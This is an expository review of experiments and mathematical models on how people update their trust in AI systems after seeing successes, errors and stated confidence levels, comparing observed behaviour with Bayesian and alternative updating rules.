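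None of these averages can show how people learn from an algorithm's record. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists the study characteristics that the researchers tested as possible explanations for the paper's results. These include the kind of AI, study quality, and the country's unemployment rate and internet use, but not whether participants saw any outcomes. Of the 83 articles in the analysis, only about half a dozen have titles that mention errors, accuracy, reliability or trust repair. Many more concern one-off reactions, such as how job applicants feel about automated interviews or how readers rate computer-written news.

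Combining people who have seen outcomes with people who have not can also produce an average that describes neither group. In Study 1 by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants clearly favoured the model if they had not seen it perform and clearly rejected it if they had. Overall, 44% of participants bet on the model, which looks like mild aversion.

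## Repeated-trial experiments: belief measured after each success and failure

The most direct way to study how people learn about an AI system is to ask how accurate they think it is, show them whether its next answer is right, and then ask again. Biswas and colleagues did this 30 times with each of 240 people. On average, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. This result seems to contradict the forecasting experiments, in which people abandoned a model that was more accurate than they were.

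### Three tasks, one assistant

Participants worked with what appeared to be a single multipurpose AI assistant. They judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips, and answered questions about pictures, with ten questions in each task. The researchers had scripted the assistant to answer three grammar questions, six travel questions and nine picture questions correctly. Task order varied so that each task came first, second and third equally often.

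For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, so even people who never delegated could learn how good the AI was. Finally, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next question right and how confident they were in their own ability.

To calculate how far each belief should have moved, the researchers used the Beta-binomial model. They estimated n, the firmness of each starting belief, from participants' predictions of how a right or a wrong answer would change their minds. Suppose someone starts at 70% with an n of 9. The Bayesian change after answer number t is

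Bayesian step = (outcome − Bayesian estimate before the answer) / (n + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the first answer is wrong, the step is (0 − 0.70)/10, or −7 points. By the tenth answer the denominator is 19, so an equally surprising error would justify a fall of only 3.7 points.

The researchers then fitted a line relating the actual changes to the Bayesian steps. A slope of 1 would mean people followed Bayes' rule, and a slope below 1 indicates conservatism. The slope was 0.52, so the person in the example would typically drop by about 3.6 points instead of 7.

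Some participants gave predictions that made no sense, such as thinking more highly of the AI after an error. The slope of 0.52 comes from the 3,430 of 7,200 changes that passed strict checks. With looser checks, 5,670 changes remained and the slope was 0.47. The slope was between 0.47 and 0.49 when the researchers assigned a standard n of 5, 10 or 20 to some of the participants without usable predictions.

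A firm prior can't explain this result, because the benchmark already accounts for how firmly each person said they held their belief. Participants changed their beliefs about half as much as they had predicted. But they may have exaggerated their predictions, because a question that begins "Imagine the AI's next answer is incorrect" prompts people to name a different number. Random error in the estimates of n would also tend to pull the slope below 1, even if everyone followed Bayes' rule.

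### Most reports did not move

A slope of about 0.5 could mean that people always move halfway, or that they sometimes move fully and otherwise not at all. *The Belief Update Gate*, a reanalysis of the same data by the same researchers, found a pattern closer to all-or-nothing. In 67.3% of trials, participants reported exactly the same number as before. When the number changed, the slope was 0.949.

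The slope of 0.949 covers only trials in which people changed their reported number, so it does not show that they follow Bayes' rule whenever they pay attention. Surprising outcomes were also more likely to change the reported number. If a random third of the reports had changed, with the same slope, the overall slope would have been about 0.31 instead of 0.49.

Participants who reported the same number again may have learned nothing, or they may have thought the change too small to report, rounded their answer, or grown tired of the question. Rounding alone probably can't explain the whole shortfall, because someone who reports only in multiples of ten will leave several small changes unreported and then jump by ten. Over many trials, these jumps should roughly make up for the unreported changes.

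Participants who never changed their estimate of the AI's accuracy in all 30 trials had as much reason to change it as everyone else, because the gap between what they expected and what the AI did was just as large. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by about 30 points on average, compared with 21 points for participants who had changed theirs at least once.

### Confidence and delegation

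Participants delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate. The paper by Biswas and colleagues is inconsistent about whether self-confidence also mattered. According to its introduction, confidence did not predict delegation after controlling for beliefs about the AI. In the results section, however, the same analysis shows a clear effect, with more confident participants delegating less (coefficient −1.54, standard error 0.34). The abstract is consistent with the results section, so the introduction appears to be wrong.

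The estimates imply that ten more points of belief in the AI would raise a 50% chance of delegating to about 55%, and ten more points of self-confidence would lower it to about 46%. A 4-point fall in belief after an error would therefore reduce that chance by only about 2 percentage points. However, these estimates combine differences between people with changes in the same person over time, so they may not show exactly how one error affects someone's next choice.

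### Should a user start afresh with each task?

A participant whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues assume a rational user would start each task afresh, and they interpret this carryover as a failure to do so.

Some of this correlation probably doesn't come from learning, because some people rate AI highly whatever the task. Participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started with beliefs about 8 points higher on average. When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, the carryover fell to 0.4 points for every 10 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. But this method tends to understate carryover when each person does so few tasks.

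The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner test, because chance determined which task a participant had just finished. For every 10 points of AI accuracy in the previous task, participants' starting belief in the next task was about 0.9 points higher. Someone who had just seen the AI get nine picture questions right would therefore start the travel task about 5 points higher than someone who had just seen it get three grammar questions right. This is reasonable evidence that some carryover is real, although the tasks differed in more than accuracy.

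A 5-point difference could be reasonable. Suppose a user starts with a Beta(7, 3) prior, which has a mean of 70%, and counts each answer from the previous task as a tenth of a case. Nine right answers out of ten would raise the estimate to 71.8%, and three out of ten would lower it to 66.4%. That gap of about 5.5 points is close to the difference among participants. They behaved as if ten answers on one task were worth one answer on another, which is a modest weight when the same system performs both tasks.

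*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, showed how this expectation can lead to bad decisions. They had 117 people assign maths problems to either ChatGPT or a human. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while humans were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to use humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones.

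After 60 practice choices with feedback, 34% of participants used the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and 55% chose the best policy. When the researchers presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% used it for everything and 73% chose the best policy. The humanlike presentation may have encouraged people to assume that an AI that beats humans on hard problems must also beat them on easy ones.

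### How many errors, and which ones

People rely less on an AI tool after seeing it make more errors, but the effect can be small. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 people watched a tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to a branching arrangement of seven. The researchers had the tool make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new tasks worth $0.50 each.

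| Errors in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Mean bid | Chance of success implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

Assuming participants were indifferent to risk and effort, a 40-point difference in the success rate they had seen changed their expectations by only 12 points. A Bayesian would react this weakly if their prior carried as much weight as about 23 observed cases, more than twice as many as the participants had just watched. But participants had to write their own prompts for the new tasks, so the tool's record should have mattered less to them if they doubted they could write good ones.

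The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce confidence in the AI more than errors on hard ones, because they are more surprising. Mean bids were $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But on a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, participants lost significantly more confidence after errors on easy diagrams.

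Older research found a clearer penalty for failures. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues, in which people distrusted automated detectors and underestimated their reliability after the detectors failed on images that seemed easy to humans.

Dreyfuss and Raux found the same pattern in beliefs about ChatGPT. Participants estimated the chance that it had solved a hard maths problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and then estimated again. A failure lowered their estimate more if the problem was easy for humans. Going from a problem that 9% of people get wrong to one that 77% get wrong would make the fall about 5 points smaller. This effect was about twice as large when the problem-solver was human. Difficulty is a good guide to human ability, but ChatGPT's success on these problems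 was unrelated to how hard people found them, so participants read too much into its failures on easy problems.

The type of mistake mattered more in a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some of the chatbot's real mistakes. All the answers were equally useless, but some misunderstood the question in a way a person might, while others misunderstood it in a stranger way. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, the chatbot might explain where to install one (an understandable mistake) or give advice on baby food (a stranger one). Participants' belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% more after the stranger mistakes than after the understandable ones, and fewer participants asked for a link to it (39% compared with 49%).

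These results may be consistent with the diagram experiment. If an easy error lowers a person's estimate by 5 percentage points more than a hard one, their bid for a $0.50 prize should fall by an extra 2.5 cents. The diagram experiment was too imprecise to rule out a difference that small. Its participants also saw ten attempts arranged by difficulty, which may have made the pattern of errors easy to learn. The researchers suggest that people mind strange errors less when they can predict them. A calculator's strengths and weaknesses are very unlike a person's, but people rely on it because they know what it can do.

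### First impressions and recent events

People's judgements often depend on the order in which they see evidence, although a Bayesian's would not if the system's accuracy stayed the same. Psychologists call the effect primacy when early evidence counts for more, and recency when late evidence does. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier research that found both effects, including trial-by-trial studies in which people gave recent outcomes extra weight.

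Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, directly tested whether the order of successes and failures matters and found almost no effect. They showed 900 people the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Some people read that the sequences were an AI's stock-market predictions, others that they were a human's, and others that they came from dice. To isolate order, the researchers paired each sequence with its reverse, so that a run of four successes came early in one and late in the other.

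For the AI and the human, whether the successes came early or late made almost no difference. For dice, people were 14 points less likely to count on success when the successes were recent, as if a failure were due. But participants saw all eight outcomes at once. Someone who sees them one at a time, over days or weeks, may forget the early ones or settle on an opinion before seeing the later ones.

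In the data from Biswas and colleagues, about 37% of reports changed in each of the first three trials of a task and about 31% in later trials. A Bayesian's beliefs also move less as evidence builds up, so this drop is not necessarily due to the power of first impressions. In the flood-forecasting experiment described earlier, people gave the algorithm more weight over time even after a very bad first forecast. None of these experiments shows that an early failure does lasting damage if people keep seeing how the system performs.

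### One system's failure and the reputation of others

People may also hold one system's errors against other systems. Biswas and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Richardson and colleagues, *One Bad Apple*, in which people used several algorithms for different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed poorly, people became less willing to use the other, unrelated ones. The researchers attribute this partly to lower confidence in what people and AI can achieve together.

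Moral judgements of one AI can also spread to others. In an experiment by Manoli and colleagues (2025), also described by Biswas and colleagues, people who saw one AI behave harmfully thought worse of AI systems in general. Participants generalised less from one human's behaviour to other humans.

Whether it is a mistake to trust one AI system less after another fails depends on what the two have in common. Products built on the same model may share its weaknesses, so an error in one is evidence about the other. A chatbot inventing a quotation is much weaker grounds for distrusting a weather model.

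### When an expert errs and an AI catches it

In many workplaces, a human expert gives the advice and an AI checks it. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whom people blame when the expert makes a mistake. In the first, 157 people played the part of students choosing courses with an adviser. In the second, 166 people imagined themselves as patients while they watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots.

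The expert worked alone, with an AI they could consult, or with an AI that monitored them automatically, and either made mistakes or made none. Every mistake was corrected before the end, so all participants saw a good final result. The expert's mistakes still lowered trust in the expert but had no detectable effect on trust in the AI, even when the AI caught them.

The AI never made a mistake, so it makes sense that trust in it did not fall. It is more surprising that trust did not rise. An AI that approved every scan would look perfect if the technician made no mistakes, so catching a real mistake is better evidence of skill than approving good work. Participants seem to have given the AI little credit for catching mistakes. But the evidence is limited, because only 219 people across the two experiments rated an AI, and the researchers did not test whether the effect on trust was significantly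 larger for the expert than for the AI.

The AI's presence did raise patients' opinion of the technician's expertise. They rated it 5.7 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, 5.0 when the technician had to ask for the AI's help, and 4.6 when the technician worked alone. Kim and colleagues found no such difference in the advising experiment. Neither experiment shows who would take the blame if the AI itself were wrong.

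### Why people seem both to overreact and to underreact

In the forecasting experiments, people appeared to overreact in their choices, whereas in the three-task experiment they underreacted in their beliefs. Watching the MBA model made far fewer people bet on it, but their estimates of its accuracy fell no more than a Bayesian's might have. After seeing both the model's performance and their own, most people in the airline experiment bet on themselves, even though on average they rated the model as the better forecaster. The apparent overreaction is therefore mostly a gap between people's beliefs and their choices, and a display that only corrected their beliefs might not close it.

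One result from the larger airline study does not fit this explanation. After watching the model, people overestimated its errors, which is an overreaction in belief. The earlier version of the study did not find this overreaction.

High expectations can also make an underreaction look like an overreaction. Someone who expects 80% accuracy should react four times as strongly to a failure as to a success. If they change their estimate by only half as much as they should each time, failures still change it four times as much as successes, so they may seem to overreact to failures even though they underreact to both. People do expect a lot of AI. In the maths experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem on average, compared with 64% for a random person, and 43% of their predictions about ChatGPT were exactly 100%, which only an error could change.

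There is little sign that people hold errors against machines more than against humans when the two have identical records. Herold and colleagues compared mostly successful sequences with the same sequences after swapping successes and failures. The share of participants who predicted another success was 56 percentage points higher after the mostly successful sequences when the source was an AI, and 61 points higher when it was a human. Participants later learned their prediction scores and chose a source for one more round. A bad score reduced the share who stayed with the AI by 18 points and the share who stayed with the human by 13, which is not a significant difference. In *The Belief Update Gate*, participants were slightly more likely to change their reported belief after an AI's error than after an equally surprising success, but those whose estimates were already very high had little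 room to raise them.

The way researchers ask about beliefs may account for some of the underreaction. Biswas and colleagues asked each person the same question after every trial, which made it easy to repeat the last answer. In the forecasting experiments, people gave their estimates only once, and the researchers compared people who had seen the model perform with people who had not. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the three-task experiment but asking each participant for a belief only once, after a randomly chosen trial.

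The exact figure of one half also depends on the choice of benchmark, and here too, as Kovach and colleagues argue, Bayes' rule allows more than one response to an unfamiliar system. It is harder to justify the behaviour of the people who never changed their estimates and were still about 30 points off after ten answers.

The forecasting experiments also had people make one choice that applied to all the remaining forecasts, while the three-task experiment let them change their minds at every question. The AI's answers in the three-task experiment were right or wrong, whereas nearly every forecast people had seen was visibly wrong by some amount. These differences could each make people quicker to give up on a forecasting model, but none of these experiments varied either one while keeping the system's record the same.

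## Mathematical models fitted to how people update

Researchers can also study learning by writing a mathematical model of how people might update, estimating its parameters from people's reports or choices, and checking how well it predicts other data. A fitted model can separate factors that an average combines, such as how optimistic someone was initially and how strongly they react to a failure. Some models describe how trust in an adviser changes as outcomes come in, and others describe how a single recommendation changes a belief about the world.

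### Separate weights for successes and failures

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang adapt the Beta-binomial model by giving successes and failures separate weights:

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

A success raises α by s and a failure raises β by f, instead of by 1 each.

Suppose a user starts with α = 8 and β = 2 and sees two successes, a failure and two more successes.

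| Outcome | Trust if s = 1 and f = 1 | Trust if s = 1 and f = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Success | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Success | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Failure | 76.9% | 66.7% |
| Success | 78.6% | 68.8% |
| Success | 80.0% | 70.6% |

With equal weights, five successes after the failure bring trust back to 83.3%. With unequal weights, it takes 15.

Unequal weights also have a permanent effect. If the system is right with probability r, trust eventually settles at

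long-run trust = r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

With equal weights, trust settles at r, the system's success rate, so a user who reacts too weakly to both successes and failures still reaches the right estimate, but more slowly. With a weight of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 75%, and further experience will not correct it. That is not necessarily a mistake, because people rated their trust rather than the system's accuracy, and they may reasonably trust a system less if its failures have serious consequences.

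Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 rounds of a simulated surveillance task. Participants steered four drones while an automatic detector, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, looked for threats in the drones' pictures. They rated their trust after every round. The researchers estimated typical parameter values from 38 people and then predicted the remaining person's trust from that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards.

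The Beta model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The older models use a linear rule, under which a late failure lowers trust as much as an early one, whereas most participants' trust settled with experience. But the comparison somewhat favored the Beta model. The researchers adapted the older models to use only the detector's record, although one of them normally also uses information about how people behave. They also did not test the simple rule of repeating each person's last rating, which might do well for people whose trust has settled. The Beta model depends on fresh ratings, and its error rose from 0.059 with a rating every second round to 0.085 with one every 25 rounds.

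### People the Beta model does not describe

Guo and Yang found three groups of participants when they sorted them by average trust and by the size of the model's prediction errors. "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust, which the model predicted with small errors. "Disbelievers" always had low trust, and "oscillators" had trust that swung widely. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, found the same three groups in a task where people made a series of linked decisions with a robot's advice.

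The name "Bayesian decision maker" is misleading because it applies to anyone whose ratings the Beta model predicts well. The model can do this with unequal weights for successes and failures, which Bayes' rule does not allow.

In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) repeated the surveillance task with 130 people and less reliable detectors, which were correct 62% to 70% of the time. The same three groups appeared at every level of reliability.

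| Group | People | Average weight of a success | Average weight of a failure | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 | 0.057 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 | 0.064 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.243 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 | 0.078 |

Failures had a larger average weight than successes across all participants, but the difference came entirely from the disbelievers, for whom a failure counted 15 times as much as a success. In the largest group, failures counted slightly less than successes. Many researchers regard a stronger response to failures as a general feature of trust in machines, but most of these participants did not show it.

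The largest group also learned very little. Their average starting values were about 232 for α and 128 for β, equivalent to 64% trust based on about 170 earlier outcomes. After seeing 66 successes and 34 failures, someone with these values would finish at 66% trust. Average parameters can misrepresent individuals, but these suggest the model fits many people well partly because their trust hardly moved.

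The model fits the oscillators poorly for a different reason. When the sum of α and β is larger, the model predicts that trust will change more slowly and that a person's ratings will cluster more closely around the prediction. The oscillators' sum averaged only about 7 at the start, and each outcome added almost nothing to it, so the model treats their swings as random scatter.

Disbelievers followed the detector without checking in 18% of rounds, compared with 42% for the largest group. They spent so much time checking that they did worse at their other task, keeping a moving circle on target, and earned a lower total score, though they were no worse at detecting threats. They were also more confident in their own performance. Chung and Yang tried to predict each person's group from seven measures of personality and attitudes, and were right 70% of the time. Always guessing the largest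 group would have done about as well, since it contained 70% of participants.

### Hidden states of trust

The Beta model requires people to keep rating their trust, which few users would do in practice. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, instead infer trust from whether people accept advice. They use a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a person is always in one of a few unobserved states and moves between them with certain probabilities. After an initial state that depends on the person's background and the first task, two sets of probabilities describe what happens:

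P(next state | current state, new task, last outcome)

P(accept the advice | state, task, last outcome)

The "last outcome" includes both whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its advice. Researchers can infer a person's hidden state of trust from whether they accept recommendations. For example, if people accepted 90% of recommendations in a high-trust state and 40% in a low-trust state, and the two states were equally likely beforehand, a single rejection would make the low-trust state 86% likely.

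Li and colleagues fitted the model to data from 245 people who judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. Each participant completed 20 tasks, and the AI was right on 15. A correct decision earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost either 5 or 20. The model with three states fitted best. It predicted the decisions of people whose data had not been used to fit it more accurately than several alternatives, including standard machine-learning methods, a model in which people weigh the expected costs and benefits of accepting advice, and an older equation for how trust changes.

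Removing the last outcome from either set of probabilities made predictions clearly worse, so outcomes seem to affect reliance both by changing a person's state and by changing what they do next in a given state. People's states were also slightly more stable when mistakes had worse consequences.

Some of the estimated moves between states are hard to interpret as changes in trust. As expected, people in the high state who had accepted advice were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there when the advice was right than when it was wrong. But people in the low state who had accepted advice were 23 points less likely to move up to the middle state when it was right. There may have been too few cases to estimate this well, since people in the low state seldom accepted advice. The states may also not be levels of trust. The researchers labelled them low, medium and high according to how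 often people in them accepted advice, and acceptance includes cases where the person would have given the same answer without the AI.

A later model in *When To Seek Help* (2024) describes people supervising a robot and has only two states, high and low trust. Whether people let the robot continue on its own depends on their trust state and the task's complexity, so the same person may rely on it for a simple task but not for a difficult one.

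Hidden-state models can represent sudden losses of trust better than the Beta model, but they do not represent how a belief becomes firmer with experience. In these models, two people in the same state have the same chance of losing trust after the same failure, even if one has seen 5 outcomes and the other 500.

### Learning to interpret an AI's confidence

All the models so far treat trust as a single level, but many AI systems state how confident they are in each answer. Users can learn both how good such a system is overall and what its stated confidence means. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can do this when the stated confidence is misleading.

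The 200 participants each completed 50 trials. In every trial, they watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI had judged most common and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer, earning one cent for each correct judgement. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so watching them didn't help. The AI was right half the time, and participants could beat chance only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy.

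The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four relations between confidence and accuracy. The table gives the median confidence for right and wrong answers, and how often participants judged the AI correctly in their first and last ten trials.

| Relation | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
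| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence about as well as they learned to use the standard scores. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. They didn't become suspicious of all its answers, since by then they accepted 92% of its right ones. With reversed confidence, they did worse than chance at first because they assumed that high confidence meant the AI was probably right. They improved a great deal but remained well behind the other groups.

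### The log-odds mapping and the learning rule

To explain this learning, Li and Steyvers assume that people translate the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate of its chance of being right, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The fraction c/(1 − c) is the odds. A confidence of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1, and 50% gives even odds, whose logarithm is zero. The person's baseline trust, b, raises or lowers their estimate at every confidence level, and w measures how strongly their estimate responds to differences in confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the stated confidence at face value, someone with w = 0 ignores it, and someone with a negative w lowers their estimate as the stated confidence rises.

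On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. With these values, the formula turns a stated confidence of 20% into an estimate of 41%, 50% into 65% and 80% into 83%. Participants therefore began by trusting the AI too much when its confidence was low.

After each trial, the person compares their estimate with the outcome, g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, g − v, is the prediction error. The person then changes both numbers in proportion to it:

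change in b = learning rate for b × (g − v)

change in w = learning rate for w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain how animals learn to associate events. A surprising outcome changes the person's mind more than an expected one. An outcome at 50% confidence leaves w unchanged, because it doesn't show whether high or low confidence is a good sign.

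Suppose that, at the start, an average participant sees the AI make a mistake after stating 90% confidence. They had estimated an 89% chance that it was right, so the prediction error is −0.89. With the learning rates estimated for mistakes by the overconfident AI (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and w from 0.69 to 0.59. The next time the AI states 90%, their estimate is 82%. Their estimate at a stated 50% also falls, from 65% to 55%, although they have seen no new outcome at that level.

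By the end of the overconfidence condition, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9. With b at −1.9 and w at 2.8, a stated confidence of 50% would mean a 13% chance that the AI was right, and 80% would mean an 88% chance. With the underconfident AI, b rose to 2.5. Attention to confidence increased in all three conditions where higher confidence meant higher accuracy.

Baseline trust changed faster after mistakes when the AI was overconfident (an estimated learning rate of 0.46, against 0.29 after right answers), but faster after right answers when it was underconfident (0.51 against 0.14). These estimates do not support a general rule that failures count for more. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that reveal most about the AI. The pattern supports this, but each rate comes from a whole series of trials, so the rates do not show how people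 could tell at the start which outcomes would be informative.

The model's predictions matched 75% of participants' judgements, compared with 50% for chance. This is evidence that the learning rule is adequate, but the researchers did not compare it with other rules, so another might fit better. In the model, someone who thinks the AI has an 80% chance of being right will call it right 80% of the time. A person who always chose the more likely answer would instead call it right every time, and the fitted estimate of their belief would be close to 100%. The fitted curves are therefore a more reliable description of people's answers than of their beliefs.

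### People who did not learn the reversed scale

Li and Steyvers classed participants as non-learners if they judged 60% or fewer of trials 31 to 50 correctly. Non-learners made up 44% of people in the reversed condition and less than 15% in each of the other conditions. The classification is rough because it depends on only 20 trials. About 13% of people who guessed at random would count as learners, and about 23% of people with a true accuracy of 70% would count as non-learners.

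Both groups in the reversed condition began by treating high confidence as a good sign. By the end, learners had come to treat it as a bad sign (average w = −2.15). Non-learners had learned to stop relying on the AI's confidence (average w = 0.01), but had not worked out that they could use it in reverse.

In the fitted model, learners changed w more than three times as fast as non-learners when the AI was right and about 30 times as fast when it was wrong. The two groups changed b at similar rates. However, the researchers had defined the groups by their results, so the learners' faster rates are partly a consequence of that definition.

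The experiment also made learning easier than it usually is. People saw the right answer after every trial, and the AI's stated confidence was a very good clue to whether its answer was right. An ideal observer could have correctly judged whether the AI was right 97% of the time, and in the standard condition, answers with a stated confidence of 60% were right about 96% of the time. People may take much longer to correct for overconfidence in a system whose right and wrong answers often have the same stated confidence.

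### How one recommendation changes a belief

The models of trust describe what people learn from outcomes, whereas Kovach and colleagues studied how people revise an opinion when the AI agrees or disagrees with it, before any outcome is known. In the age-judgement task, 377 participants each looked at 160 photographs. For every photograph, they used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21, saw the AI's recommendation ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21"), and could then change their answer. A randomly chosen answer determined their chance of a $6 bonus, so they had a reason to report both beliefs truthfully. After removing rounds that ran out of time, the researchers had 60,252 pairs of beliefs.

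Participants left their belief unchanged 78.6% of the time. Their average changes followed three patterns:

- Agreement changed almost nothing when people were already confident. If they gave at least a 90% chance of "over 21" and the AI agreed, their belief changed by 0.8 points on average.
- Disagreement had a large effect on confident people. Those who gave a chance of 10% or less raised it from 2.5% to 31.8% on average when the AI said "over 21". Those who gave at least 90% lowered it from 97.6% to 77.6% when the AI said "under 21".
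- Disagreement had a smaller effect on unsure people. Those who leaned only slightly the other way moved by about 8 points.

The researchers also estimated how strong a starting belief had to be before agreement no longer changed it. On average, beliefs stopped moving after "over 21" if the starting belief was above 62%, and after "under 21" if it was below 31%.

Half the participants knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time and how often it was right for each age group, while the other half were given no information about its accuracy. The two groups updated similarly, perhaps because the uninformed group already had a good idea of the AI's accuracy, estimating it at 67% on average.

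### Three rules for a single update

Kovach and colleagues fitted three rules to these data. The quasi-Bayesian rule is a flexible version of Bayes' rule that economists had previously used to study radiologists. In terms of odds, it is

final odds = e^a × (starting odds)^p × (strength of the advice)^q

The strength of the advice is how often the AI makes the recommendation when it is true, divided by how often it makes it when it is false. For "over 21", this is 82.5%/30%, or 2.75. If p and q are 1 and a is 0, the formula is Bayes' rule. A q below 1 means people underweight the advice, a p below 1 means they underweight their starting belief, and a positive a means they lean towards "over 21" regardless of the evidence. The estimates were 0.51 for q, 0.78 for p and 0.14 for a.

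The contraction rule moves the person a fixed share of the way from their starting belief to a target that depends only on the recommendation:

final belief = k × starting belief + (1 − k) × target

The estimated targets were 85% after "over 21" and 14% after "under 21". People kept a weight of 0.70 on their starting belief after "over 21" and 0.77 after "under 21".

Weighted inertial updating assumes that people change their minds only if the advice contradicts them. Someone who hears "more likely over 21" and already believes the chance is at least 50% does nothing. Anyone below 50% moves part of the way towards it:

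final belief = k × starting belief + (1 − k) × 50%

The estimate of k was 0.44. A more flexible version estimates the thresholds instead of fixing them at 50%. These were 68% after "over 21" and 41% after "under 21", and the estimate of k was 0.59.

The table compares what people did with what each rule predicts from these estimates. The Bayes' rule predictions assume that, for a given true age, the AI's errors are unrelated to the participant's.

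| | Starts at 2.5%, AI says "over" | Starts at 45%, AI says "over" | Starts at 65%, AI says "over" | Starts at 97.6%, AI says "under" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average final belief** | **32%** | **about 53%** | **about 65%** | **78%** |
| Bayes' rule | 7% | 69% | 84% | 91% |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 10% | 62% | 76% | 91% |
| Contraction | 27% | 57% | 71% | 78% |
| Inertial, 50% threshold | 29% | 48% | 65% | 71% |
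| Inertial, fitted thresholds | 29% | 54% | 66% | 74% |

The quasi-Bayesian rule fails because it multiplies odds. Someone at 2.5% has odds of 1 to 39, and advice with a strength of 2.75 improves them only to about 1 to 14. The same advice moves someone near 50% much further, because a given change in odds makes the largest difference to a probability in the middle of the scale. People instead moved further at the low end, from 2.5% to 32%, than near the middle, from 45% to 53%. A Bayesian would have to treat the advice as having a strength of about 18 to make the first move and about 1.4 to make the second, so underweighting the advice everywhere cannot produce both results.

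Kovach and colleagues also tested a version of the quasi-Bayesian rule that allows for people's true beliefs being less extreme than the ones they report. For example, someone who reports 2% may not really be so sure. This version still predicted people's answers less accurately than the other two rules.

The contraction rule fits disagreement well, but it oddly predicts that agreement can make people less confident. For example, if someone is 95% sure that a person is over 21 and the AI agrees, the rule lowers that confidence to 92%, because 95% is above the target. The rule also predicts that people will almost always adjust their answers a little, but most answers did not change. Inertial updating does better on both points. Given how accurate the participants and the AI were, it predicts that between 56% and 85% of answers will stay the same, and 78.6% did.

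The researchers estimated each rule from 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 100 times.

| Rule | Parameters | Average squared error | Share of predictable updating captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Bayesian | 3 | 0.0402 | 42% |
| Contraction | 4 | 0.0336 | 91% |
| Inertial, 50% threshold | 1 | 0.0336 | 91% |
| Inertial, fitted thresholds | 3 | 0.0330 | 95% |

The last column measures how much of the predictable part of people's updating each rule captures, compared with assuming they never update. The simple inertial rule's fit is impressive because the rule has only one parameter and could not fit most other patterns of updating, whereas a flexible rule might fit almost anything. But even the best rule is typically off by about 18 percentage points on an individual answer, compared with about 20 for the quasi-Bayesian rule. The rules describe average behaviour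 much better than they predict what someone will do with a particular photograph.

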